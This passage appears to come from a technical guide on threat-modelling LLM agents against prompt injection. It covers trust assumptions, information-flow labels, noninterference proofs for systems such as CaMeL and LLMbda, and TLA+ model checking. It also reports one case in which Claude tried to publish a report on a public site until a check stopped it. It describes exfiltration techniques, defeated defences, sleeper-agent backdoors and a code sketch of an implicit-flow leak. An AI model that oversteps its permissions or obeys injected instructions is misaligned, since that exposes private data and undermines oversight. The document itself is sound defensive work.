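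The proof has to be about events, such as which record entered the prompt and where an email went, rather than the wording of the email. The set of all possible texts includes every customer's record, even those the model has never seen. The analyst must also show that the model has no other source of records, such as training on old emails. Moon and Varshney accept a similar limit, as their proofs cover actions and system states but not whether a message is true.

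The any-output assumption can hardly be wrong about the model, but an analysis that uses it can still miss a route by which data can leave the system, as with the `ping` command that carried secret keys out of Claude Code. Moon and Varshney therefore require every outside effect to pass through the interface they model. Designing for the any-output assumption also makes the assistant less useful to customers. Someone who writes from an unregistered address can't receive account details at that address, and the assistant can't handle a question that involves two customers' records.

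The untrusted-input assumption is more lenient when all the text in the prompt is trusted. Every run of the support assistant starts with an outsider's email, so the two assumptions give the same result for it. They would differ if, for example, a nightly job used the same model to read staff notes and remind customers about overdue payments. No outsider's text enters that job's prompt, so an analyst using the untrusted-input assumption would let it look up records and send emails with no check on recipients.

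*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes this assumption precise for agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted. It compares an agent whose model may obey instructions in untrusted text with a reference agent whose model never does. Both have the same plan and the same monitor. The first agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent shares all its leaks. For example, suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected order to send the calendar gains the attacker nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same reply. An injection that extracts Alice's password-reset code is a leak the reference agent doesn't share, because no ordinary request would have revealed the code.

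Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. Dongol assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. If the monitor withdraws the tools only after the email has arrived, the model can send out whatever was already in the agent's memory. The support assistant couldn't use this defence, because its first step is to read an email and it would then be unable to reply. The theorem also wouldn't apply without a redesign, because the model chooses each tool call instead of following a fixed plan.

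The bounded-output assumption is a simple contract that states a set of outputs and the conditions under which the model stays within it. Suppose the parser accepts only a number from 1 to 40. Ordinary code then picks the matching standard reply, fills it in from the sender's record and sends it to the registered address. An analyst can check all forty replies, but the assistant can no longer answer unusual questions. The assumption is much less reliable if it depends on training. For example, an analyst might assume that training makes the model look up only the sender's own record when the email is in English. An update to the model could change that behaviour without anybody noticing.

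The stated set may also allow more harm than it appears to. Anthropic once limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that came from the user, from a search or from pages the tool had already fetched. Willison reports that Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter, so that Claude's path through the links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Every address was within the set. Anthropic has since excluded links found on fetched pages.

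A measured rate supports an estimate rather than a guarantee. If 2% of test attacks got the assistant to disclose a record, and the company faced 500 similar attacks a year, it could expect about 10 disclosures. Assuming a measured rate doesn't make the assistant less useful, but it requires a large test of the exact version in use. The estimate will be too low if real attackers are better than the testers. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes an experiment by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

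### Why over-approximation overstates risk

The any-output assumption is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real component can show, and perhaps more. Let R be the set of things the real system can do and M the set of things its model can do. If R ⊆ M and nothing in M leaks a record, then nothing in R does either. The converse fails, because a leak in M may depend on an output that the real component would almost never produce. An analyst can therefore rely on a proof that an attack is impossible, but should test any attack the analysis finds before calling it practical.

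Risk estimates become less useful for the same reason. Under the any-output assumption, the basic assistant leaks records whether its model follows half of all injected instructions or one in a million. If the analyst treats the leak as certain, every design without a hard check gets the same score, and the company can't tell whether a better model would help. An over-approximation also can't show that customers will get answers, because it allows the model to output nothing.

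The untrusted-input assumption is an over-approximation only if the model really does behave as intended on trusted text.

### Harm without an attacker

The nightly job could confuse two customers with the same name and send one of them the other's balance. No hostile text is involved, so an analyst using the untrusted-input assumption would not look for this error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an invoice agent that renews an expiring software subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. Each component permits the payment, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

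A backdoor can have the same effect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include attackers who tamper with training data or model files. Such an attacker could choose a trigger that appears in trusted text, such as a date or a product name, so an analyst who looks only for hostile text at run time would miss the backdoor.

A model might also pursue an aim that conflicts with the developer's. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which "sleeper agents", models that behave differently in training and in deployment, kept their hidden behaviour through standard safety training. Such a model can cause harm without hostile input, and good test results are only weak evidence that a model has no such aim, because it may recognise when it is being tested.

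The any-output assumption covers all these cases because it does not depend on why the model produced an output. It is the right choice when the harm would be serious even if unintended, or when nobody can vouch for the model. Sending a customer's balance to the wrong person is a disclosure whatever the cause, so the nightly job needs the same recipient check as the email assistant.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

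Two popular checks apply the untrusted-input assumption without any formal analysis. The first comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could be used to steal the data. An attacker can easily trick a system with all three into handing over the data, and the reliable defence is to remove one. The basic support assistant has all three. It needs customers' emails and records to do its job, so the company has to restrict outgoing messages, as the one-customer rule does.

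An analyst who relies on the trifecta will miss systems that can do damage without sending anything. If the assistant lost its email tool but gained one for cancelling orders, it would no longer have all three features, but a stranger could still use it to cancel a customer's order. Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. An analyst who checks only for the three features would also reject some safe designs. The version with forty standard replies reads strangers' emails, uses private records and sends messages, but an attacker can at most make it send a customer the wrong standard reply.

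Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three within a single session (without starting a fresh context window), the agent should not operate autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or some other reliable validation.

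The rule forbids the basic assistant from running unsupervised. Without [A], the assistant could answer only trusted senders, and without [B], it could answer only general questions. Meta counts an email agent as [AB] if it can write only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The one-customer rule fits this pattern, because record data can go only to the customer it concerns. Meta's rule takes its name from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which also counts an input as untrustworthy if its grammar is complicated, whoever sent it. By that standard, even the staff notes in the nightly job would count as untrustworthy.

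The nightly job passes Meta's rule as [BC] if the company trusts its staff's notes, although it could still send a balance to the wrong customer. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes. An assistant with no access to records seems to pass as [AC], although a stranger could use it to send fraudulent messages from the company's address. Willison objected that this pairing can cause harm, and Meta relabelled the two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system. If the company's mail server counts as one, the assistant fails, so the result depends on how the analyst classifies the server.

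The rule also forbids some fairly harmless designs. An assistant that could only read emails, look up records and mark emails as answered would have all three properties, but the worst outcome would be that a customer gets no reply.

Human approval is a weak substitute for removing a property. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. What the person approves also matters. Dongol models an agent whose user approves sending one email without specifying its contents, so an injected instruction can use the approval to send private data. If the user approves the exact message, the attacker can't change its contents, but might still learn something from when it arrives.

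### How far to distrust the model

The case for treating the model as wholly untrusted starts from the limits of evidence about models. Moon and Varshney argue that no method applied to the model itself can guarantee that a system will never take a given action, because the result always depends on what the model has learned. Dehghantanha says operators must assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Willison writes that a filter that catches 95% of attacks fails by web security standards.

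The argument against the any-output assumption is that it leaves out how much more robust models have become. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested coding agents for Anthropic, running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With no additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An any-output analysis would treat these models as identical. With auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. Auto mode also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of human approval, so a company that distrusts models and relies on a human approver instead may be less safe.

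Strict enforcement can also make a system less useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the loss of usefulness varies with the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that policy checks halved the usefulness of CaMeL, a leading defence, on a set of banking tasks. The paper's own agent, with enforcement always on, did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks turned off.

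Measured robustness is a good reason to prefer one model to another, but it doesn't justify leaving out a simple check. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its figure of zero, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Johann Rehberger had found an attack that worked about 80% of the time, though it was not a classic prompt injection. The one-customer rule needs little code, so the support assistant should have it even with the most robust model available, despite some loss of convenience. No such rule can stop the model from giving a customer bad advice, so the analyst's best evidence about that risk is a measured rate.

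An analyst can use different assumptions for different harms in the same system.

| Stakes | Access to the model | Available evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or irreversible harm, whatever the cause, such as a leaked record | None needed | A complete list of the ways out, and code that checks each one | Any output |
| Harm that is serious only if somebody directs it, such as mass changes to delivery dates that staff could correct one at a time | Control over what enters the prompt | Reliable records of where each input came from, and good reasons to trust the model's supplier | Any output after untrusted input |
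| Serious harm that a narrow output format would prevent | Control over the output format or parser | Code that enforces the limit, and a way to notice when its conditions fail | Bounded output |
| Limited harm that no simple rule can block, such as bad advice in a reply | Ability to run many tests on the exact version in use | Recent tests by attackers who adapt to the defences | Measured rate |
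| Negligible harm, or a check that the design works at all | Ordinary use | Ordinary functional tests | Intended behaviour |

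## Tracking trust and secrecy through the component with labels

Under the any-output assumption, an analyst plans for the same outputs whatever the model has read. The analyst can write finer rules, still without trusting the model, by recording what went into each output. A label attached to data records how secret the data is and how far its source is trusted. Information-flow control carries labels along with the data and blocks flows that a policy forbids. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for ordinary programs. It suits language models because its rules depend on where text came from, so nobody has to judge whether the text contains an attack.

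### How labels combine

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. These give four labels: {} for trusted public data, {U}, {S} and {U, S}. Data with label a may flow to a place with label b, written a ⊑ b, if b contains every mark in a. Trusted public data may go anywhere, while data labelled {U, S} may go only where the policy accepts both marks.

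The join of two labels, a ⊔ b, is the lowest label that both may flow to. With these marks, the join is the union, so {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S}. A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of labels has a join and a highest label below both.

In ordinary code, the sum of two numbers takes the join of their labels. A language model needs a blunter rule, because any word in the prompt might have affected any word of the output. The output therefore carries the join of everything in the model's context:

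label(output) = label(instructions) ⊔ label(email) ⊔ label(tool results)

Rewording text doesn't make its label less restrictive. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) treats a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted, even when a separate model with no tools wrote the summary. Otherwise an attacker could make an instruction look trustworthy by having a model rephrase it.

Labels also have to cover decisions. If a program sends the word "hello" only when a customer's balance exceeds $1,000, anyone who receives the word learns that the balance is above that amount. Tracking systems therefore keep a program-counter label, which is the join of the labels on every condition that led to the current instruction. They combine it with the label on anything that instruction writes or sends.

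*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that shows why labels should track the data that influenced an output rather than the output's wording. The attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about somebody and asks an assistant to tidy it. The assistant refuses to delete the true entries, so the attacker learns which are true. A filter that searches the assistant's output for secrets would miss this leak because the assistant added no text, but a label would catch it because the assistant had the person's records in its context when it edited the page.

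### Labels in the support assistant

Take the stranger's injected request for a named customer's record, and call the customer Ms Okafor. The labels develop as follows.

| Step | Label of the data or request | Label of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly inserts the fixed instructions and tool descriptions | {} | {} |
| Prompt assembly adds the email | {U} | {U} |
| The model requests Ms Okafor's record | {U} | {U} |
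| The executor fetches the record, parts of which customers wrote | {U, S} | {U} |
| Prompt assembly adds the record | {U, S} | {U, S} |
| The model requests an email to the stranger | {U, S} | {U, S} |

An outside address may receive data with the label {U}, but not data that carries S, so the executor must refuse the last request. It allowed the lookup because a lookup sends nothing outside the company. A rule that accepted only trusted lookup requests would disable the assistant, since every request follows an email.

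The refusal is correct, but the same rule would also refuse a reply to Ms Okafor about her own record, because the mark S doesn't record whose secret the data is. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each piece of data with the set of people who may read it. When a prompt combines two pieces of data, its set contains only the people who may read both.

Ms Okafor's record would list the support staff and her registered address as its permitted readers. The executor can then send her the reply and refuse to send it to the stranger. If the attacker is also a customer and gets the model to fetch both records, only the staff are in both reader sets, so the assistant can't write to any customer. The one-customer rule, which the company had to write by hand, follows from intersecting the reader sets.

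The hand-written rule still has an advantage. It refuses the second lookup, so the assistant can go on to answer the first customer. If labels are checked only when the assistant tries to send the email, the second record is already in the context. Kravchenko and colleagues avoid this by working out the label that a call would produce before running it. Advance checks are essential for tools that read and send in one step, such as their example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it out. Nothing secret is in the context before the call, so a check on the current label would let the email go.

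The support assistant's policy does not use the mark U, because if send-email required trusted text, the assistant could never send a reply. An injected instruction can therefore still make the assistant send Ms Okafor a false statement about her account.

### Noninterference

Noninterference is the property that changing secret inputs cannot change public outputs. In the support assistant, it would mean that a stranger sees the same thing whatever Ms Okafor's record contains. The version for trust is that changing untrusted inputs cannot change trusted outputs.

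Two runs of a language model with identical inputs can produce different text, so noninterference must be defined in terms of probabilities. Let μ be the probability distribution over visible results when the record has one content, and ν the distribution when it has another. Probabilistic noninterference requires μ = ν.

This is too strict for a system that sometimes produces no visible result. A run may loop forever, crash or be halted by a policy check, and how often this happens may depend on the secret. The probabilities of the visible results then add up to less than 1. Garby and colleagues require only that μ and ν be compatible, meaning that some third set of probabilities ω is at least as large as both for every result and adds up to no more than 1.

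Suppose that with one record the stranger gets reply X with probability 0.5 and reply Y with probability 0.3, and the run stops otherwise. With another record the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. The larger values for each reply, 0.5 and 0.5, add up to 1, so the two are compatible. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.1 with one record but 0.3 and 0.6 with the other, the larger values would add up to 1.4, which is more than 1, so the system would fail the test. For programs that always finish, compatible probabilities must be equal. For programs that may not finish, the difference between them, ½Σ|μ − ν|, is at most the average probability of stopping, which is 0.15 in the first example.

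This property is called termination-insensitive because it allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes. For example, a version of the assistant might check Ms Okafor's balance in a side conversation, crash if it is above a threshold, and otherwise discard the result and send the stranger a harmless reply. The reply contains no secret, but whether it arrives reveals one bit about the balance. An attacker who could choose the threshold would need only 20 emails to find a balance of up to $1,000,000 to the nearest dollar. An analyst who relies on a termination-insensitive guarantee should therefore ask how often an outsider can repeat a run and see whether it finished.

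### From two models to a calculus

In Willison's dual-model pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools and can only return values. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can still affect a value the plan uses, such as the account number for a payment.

CaMeL adds labels to this pattern. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program, which a special interpreter runs. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy about which values it accepts. FIDES lets the planner work step by step. It keeps one label for all the planner's input so far and checks every tool call against that label. It can also hide an untrusted result in a variable that the planner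 cannot read, so that the result does not raise the planner's label.

Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES has a noninterference theorem for only one fixed agent loop, and that its secrecy guarantee does not cover secrets that affect which code runs. They also note that CaMeL can run any program its planner writes, but has no comparable theorem.

The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language with built-in commands for prompting a model, copying a conversation, clearing it and running code that the model writes. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. A programmer can build a quarantined model in a few lines by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and giving the cleared copy the untrusted text.

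In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find an email and send its author a reminder about a meeting. The email contains an injected request to send a cancellation instead. An agent that uses one conversation for everything sends the cancellation, which carries the label {U}. A second agent writes its program before reading the email and uses a quarantined model only to extract the sender's address. It sends the correct reminder. The reminder's subject and body are trusted, so the attacker can't affect them. The address came from the email, so it remains untrusted, and the example's policy doesn't protect it.

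Garby and colleagues' main theorem is that every LLMbda program has the termination-insensitive property, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. To prove it, they define a second way of running a program, which skips any step whose label rises above what the observer may see and inserts a dummy value. This version never uses the secrets, so it gives the same probabilities for both. It also assigns each visible result at least as much probability as the real run does. Its probabilities therefore serve as ω.

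Lean, a programming language with a proof checker, has verified the theorem. The proof covers the same interpreter that calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the one in the proof. The theorem still assumes that the programmer labels every source correctly and puts a check at every sensitive tool. It also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, although real mail servers and databases are outside it.

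In typical uses of these designs, a trusted person sets the task. Girrens and Wang, for example, exclude attacks in the user's own request. The support assistant has no trusted user, because its tasks arrive in strangers' emails. The company would have to supply the plan instead: fetch the record that belongs to the sender's address, have a quarantined model draft an answer, and send it to the registered address. An assistant with this plan couldn't handle unforeseen requests.

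### Where the tracking has to reach

Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. One involves a variable on a branch that the program doesn't take, as in this sketch:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and is labelled secret, because the change happened under a secret condition. The program then skips `rich = False`. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so `rich` stays true and public, and the program sends the email. If the balance is below the threshold, `rich` becomes false and the program sends no email. The stranger therefore learns whether the balance is above the threshold, although no secret value reached the email tool.

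The standard remedy is to halt any program that tries to change public data under a secret condition. LLMbda has no variables to reassign, so it applies this rule to its conversation, which can change. Halting can itself reveal a bit, which the theorem allows. SPA, the system from Girrens and Wang, avoids the problem by restricting the language its planner writes in. A plan cannot reassign a variable or use a value outside the branch that created it, and a checker examines both branches before any tool runs.

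The other leak is in the ordinary Python loop around CaMeL's interpreter, which retries after a failure and isn't covered by the tracking. A secret can determine whether a policy check blocks an attempt, so one attempt can reveal one bit of it, and repeated attempts with different tests can reveal all of it. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, but this gives no formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues instead let their agent practise on made-up data, where failures reveal no secrets, before it writes the final plan. SPA calls its planner once per request and never reports a failure back to it.

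These leaks are hard to exploit in practice. CaMeL's planner writes the program before untrusted text can reach it, so an attacker would need another way to influence the planner. But an analyst who applies the any-output assumption to the planner can't rely on this protection.

Tracking therefore has to cover the effects of code that didn't run, as well as any code that reacts to a refusal. In the support assistant, the code that reacts to refusals includes retry queues, error logs and automatic apologies. If the system sends "we could not process your request" whenever the executor blocks an email, that apology is also an output and needs a label. Prompt assembly should be checked too, because it mostly consists of inserting text into fixed strings. Garby and colleagues noticed that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a fixed string.

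### Results on banking tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to carry out tasks while some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. Its banking section has 16 tasks and 9 attacks, which make 144 pairs. Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and ran it three times on each pair with each of three models. Randori resisted the attack in all but 2 of the 1,296 runs.

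The next table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, for two of the models.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 64.6% |
| Randori, unable to endorse data | Not run | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The last two rows show that policy checks roughly halve CaMeL's usefulness. The comparison favours Randori because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. For example, Randori's tool for scheduling a payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient. The figures also have wide margins of error, about 19 to 27 percentage points either way.

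The security results are weaker evidence about labels than they seem, because in 97 of the 144 pairs the attack needs a tool call that the plan would never contain. Writing the plan before reading any data is usually enough to defeat these attacks, so only the other 47 pairs test the labels. Even with its checks off, CaMeL let through just 5 attacks in 622 completed runs. Two of the 5 were among those 97 pairs. Their task was to follow the instructions in a file, and CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that would carry out whatever the file contained, so fixing the plan in advance gave no protection.

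Both of Randori's failures occurred with GPT-5.2, on the same task and under the same attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it specified, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. The plan marked the contents as trusted because the payment tool would otherwise have refused them.

The theorem doesn't cover these failures, because the unconditional guarantee applies only to plans that never declare untrusted data trusted. The guarantee about secrets holds even for plans that do. Without the declaration, Randori would have blocked the fraudulent payment, but also honest payments of the same kind. CaMeL's developers also place this case outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues argue that labels can't solve it, because the user had left the decision to a file that somebody else could edit. That is a fair account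 of what labels can do, but the attacker still gets the money, so a bank's threat model has to include this case.

### Labels that only accumulate

The main objection to labels is that they only become more restrictive, until the agent can do almost nothing. Kravchenko and colleagues prove a version of this. In their system, the label after n inputs combines the starting label with the labels of all n inputs, and each input can only remove readers or lower trust. If a call fails because the data isn't trusted enough or the recipient isn't allowed to read it, reading more inputs won't make the call succeed.

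Girrens and Wang tested how labels affect security and task completion across all four sections of AgentDojo. Without labels, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks when nobody was attacking, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With labels, no attack succeeded in 949 runs, but the share of completed tasks fell to 29.0%. The checker rejected about half of all plans, mostly because they passed the output of an untrusted tool to a tool that required trusted input. The labels therefore prevented four attacks, all on banking task 12, which asks the agent to follow a file. Labels might prevent more attacks if the attacks were stronger, but they would still reduce task completion, because many ordinary tasks require acting on information from outside.

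### Endorsement and declassification

Endorsement is a deliberate, recorded decision to treat data as more trusted than its label indicates. Declassification is the same kind of decision to treat data as less secret. Neither preserves noninterference for the data concerned, so an analyst needs to know how much each one lets through.

Endorsement is safest when the data can take only a few values. Suppose a quarantined model reads an email and chooses one of the forty standard replies. If the company endorses that choice, an attacker controls at most log₂ n bits for n options, or about 5.3 bits for forty replies. Ordinary code has to confirm that the answer is on the list. Garby and colleagues suggest this construction but have not proved the bound for it. The construction does not help with account numbers or payment amounts, the data the banking agent most needs to endorse, because they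 can take too many values.

LLMbda limits the damage in two ways. First, another theorem checked in Lean shows that endorsing untrusted data can never expose a secret. Second, an endorsement has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted label, so an attacker can't just have the model write code that endorses the attacker's text. This second protection fails if an earlier endorsement has removed the mark U, so Garby and colleagues describe an optional wrapper that marks endorsed data and blocks any further endorsement of it.

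Some systems let a model decide what to declassify. FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues built, intercepts every message an agent tries to send. When the decision to release a message depends on its meaning, FlowSeal has a model in a separate conversation compare the message with the protected records. Across eight attacks, 0 to 3.3% of protected items leaked, whereas three new attacks extracted 43.8 to 75.6% from an earlier defence based on prompts. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Because a model makes some of the release decisions, FlowSeal offers a measured leak rate at the point of declassification rather than a guarantee.

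### Confined sub-tasks and fixed plans

APPA, from Kravchenko and colleagues, keeps untrusted text out of the main conversation. When the agent needs to read something risky, it starts a child conversation that inherits the parent's label. Only the child's label changes when it reads the text. The child can then return an answer in a form the parent fixed in advance, such as yes or no, a number within limits, or an item from a list. If the parent abandons the child, the parent's label stays as it was.

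In one example, a support agent has a child agent read a public issue tracker and return only a ticket number, a severity and a component. This fixed form limits how much the child can return, but the answer can still be false. For example, an injected instruction could make the child report the wrong severity. The company has to decide whether to endorse such answers, which means treating them as trusted.

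APPA also lets an authority, such as a manager or a written rule, approve a call that the labels would block. The agent can't reuse the approval, because it covers one exact call and leaves the label unchanged. Kravchenko and colleagues describe the result as authorised and audited release rather than noninterference.

On APPA's own benchmark of 20 office workflows, its agents completed 176 to 180 of 200 tasks, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. One model's completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without child conversations, and to 35.0% when APPA no longer suggested ways around a refusal. Much of the agents' success therefore came from recovering after blocked calls. The benchmark is small, and abandoning a child conversation doesn't undo its side effects, such as an email it has already sent.

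SPA gives up flexibility to keep its labels strict: the planner writes one complete plan for each request and can't revise it after seeing results. Later requests can reuse earlier results, which matters for agents with memory. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that an agent saves on Monday and pays on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, it does no harm until the agent pays. SPA shows Tuesday's planner only a description of the invoice. When the plan retrieves the invoice itself, the invoice still has its original label, so the payment tool can refuse the account number.

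In tests with several requests in a row, agents retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available. The share of completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3% when labels were turned on. The attacks rarely targeted memory, so these tests provide little evidence of how well SPA resists delayed attacks.

### Memory with a confirmation gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats as trusted only what the user has typed and what somebody has confirmed at a gate. The agent can refer to everything else in its memory only through handles, which are references that don't reveal the content. The proof assistant Lean has checked two theorems about this design for a single user.

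Under the first theorem, Action Integrity, every argument to a sensitive tool is either an exact copy of something the user typed or something the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, covers two runs with the same typed inputs and random choices but different untrusted content. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves identically.

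This is noninterference relative to what the gate displays. Untrusted content can still influence the agent through the display, and a value that somebody wrongly confirms counts as trusted. A confirmation also lasts, and it is tied to a value and a tool but not to the purpose, the date or the other arguments. A user who confirms an account number for one small payment has also allowed the agent to use that number for a much larger one.

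Anthropic's study of permission prompts found that people are poor at deciding which requests to approve, so the gate's reviewer may be the weakest part of the design. Jiang and colleagues also allow a model to review the requests. They let confirmations from many users accumulate until an item in shared memory no longer needs confirming, so later users rely on the judgement of people they don't know.

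### Measuring influence instead of assuming it

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, replace the rule that every input affects every output with a measurement. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. GIF considers small random changes to the embeddings of one passage, with variance τ, and estimates how much the model's next word reveals about those changes. The score is

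GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

Here J describes how the changes move the model's internal state, W turns that state into a score for each possible next word, and F describes how changes in those scores affect the probabilities. A passage that hardly affects the probabilities has an estimated influence near zero. In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV. The instruction has an estimated influence of 82 bits on the model's hiring recommendation, compared with 27 bits for the employer's criteria.

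A proof checked in Lean shows that the true information flow is at most the score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. This bound is local, covering only tiny changes around one particular prompt and their effect on one next word. A real attacker can replace whole sentences, and a passage that has little influence in one wording may have a lot in another.

A low score therefore doesn't justify removing a label, but outputs with high scores are worth reviewing. Štorek and colleagues use the scores for review, passing the most influential passages to a small model that makes the final decision. Given these passages, small models matched or beat GPT-5.5 at judging which outputs broke the rules, at up to 81 times lower cost.

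### What goes into the threat model

Labelling gives the analyst a list of permitted flows, which is short for the support assistant. A reviewer can compare this list with the system diagram.

| Flow | When the policy permits it |
|---|---|
| Email → prompt → lookup request | Always, because a lookup sends nothing outside the company |
| Record → prompt → outgoing email | When the recipient may read every record in the prompt |
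| Record → approver or log | When everyone with access belongs to the support staff |
| Email or record → fixed instructions, tool descriptions or training data | Never |

The same labels can also appear in a formal model of the system, such as an Alloy model that searches for forbidden flows.

The threat model should also list every exception, with an owner and a reason for each, because none of the theorems shows that a particular exception is wise. The list should include how labels are assigned, since an error there affects every later step.

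| Exception | What it weakens | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| The company endorses the model's choice among forty standard replies | Trust: an attacker can pick the reply | Whether any reply would do harm if an attacker chose it |
| An approver releases a message to an unregistered address | Secrecy of that record | Whether the approver sees the exact text and address, and whether the approval covers only one message |
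| The system sends an automatic apology after a refusal | Secrecy, by up to one bit per email | Whether the refusal can depend on what a record contains, and how many emails one sender may send |
| Staff mark a database field as trusted | Trust in everything that uses the field | Who can write to the field, including through the sign-up form |

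## Searching the system's possible states for unsafe sequences

Labels restrict where data may go, but some failures depend on the order of events. For example, two lookups in a row defeat an executor that checks only the last record it fetched. An analyst can easily overlook such a sequence, but model checking can find it by automatically searching all the states of a finite formal model for one that violates a stated property.

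### States, transitions and forbidden conditions

In a formal model, a state is the set of values that the variables have at one moment, and a transition is an operation that changes the state. The state space consists of the states that the system can reach from its starting point and the transitions between them. A path through the state space is an execution trace. These definitions follow *VeriNC* (2026), which applies model checking to computing inside networks.

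TLA+ is a common language for such models. According to ahelwer.ca's *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (2024), newcomers learn to supply the variables, their starting values, the actions that change them, and the invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. The program TLC then examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. If it reaches a state that breaks an invariant, it prints the trace that led there. Because TLC examines nearer states first, no shorter trace leads to a violation.

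An analyst can also leave a choice open, in which case TLC tries every option. Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+, explains this with noughts and crosses in Computer Things' *Adversarial Nondeterminism* (2021). To find out whether a program can lose, its opponent should try all eight possible replies to the program's opening move, good or bad, then all six possible replies on each of the eight boards left after the program moves again, and so on. If the program loses any of these games, it has a bug.

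In a model of the support assistant, the language model is the opponent and may request any lookup or any email at every point. Because of this any-output assumption, the analyst doesn't have to represent the wording of the stranger's email or anything inside the language model. The search shows whether a leak is possible, but not how likely it is.

### A model of the support assistant

The smallest useful model has two customers, Ms Okafor and an attacker who also has an account, and one stranger who is not a customer. It covers the handling of one incoming email and ends when the assistant sends a reply. It needs three variables:

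- `prompt` is the set of customers whose records are in the prompt (4 possible sets).
- `last` is the customer whose record the executor fetched last, or "none" (3 values).
- `to` is the address that received the reply, or "nobody" (4 values).

In TLA+, a prime marks a variable's value after the step, `\E` means "for some", and `#` means "is not equal to". The basic assistant looks like this:

```
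Init == prompt = {} /\ last = "none" /\ to = "nobody"

Lookup(c) == /\ to = "nobody"
             /\ prompt' = prompt \union {c}
             /\ last' = c
             /\ to' = to

Send(a) ==   /\ to = "nobody"
             /\ to' = a
             /\ UNCHANGED <<prompt, last>>

Next == \/ \E c \in {"okafor", "attacker"} : Lookup(c)
        \/ \E a \in {"okafor", "attacker", "stranger"} : Send(a)

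NoLeak == to # "nobody" => prompt \subseteq {to}
```

The invariant `NoLeak` requires that the prompt for any sent reply contained no records except the recipient's. It treats the reply as containing everything in the prompt, as the labels did.

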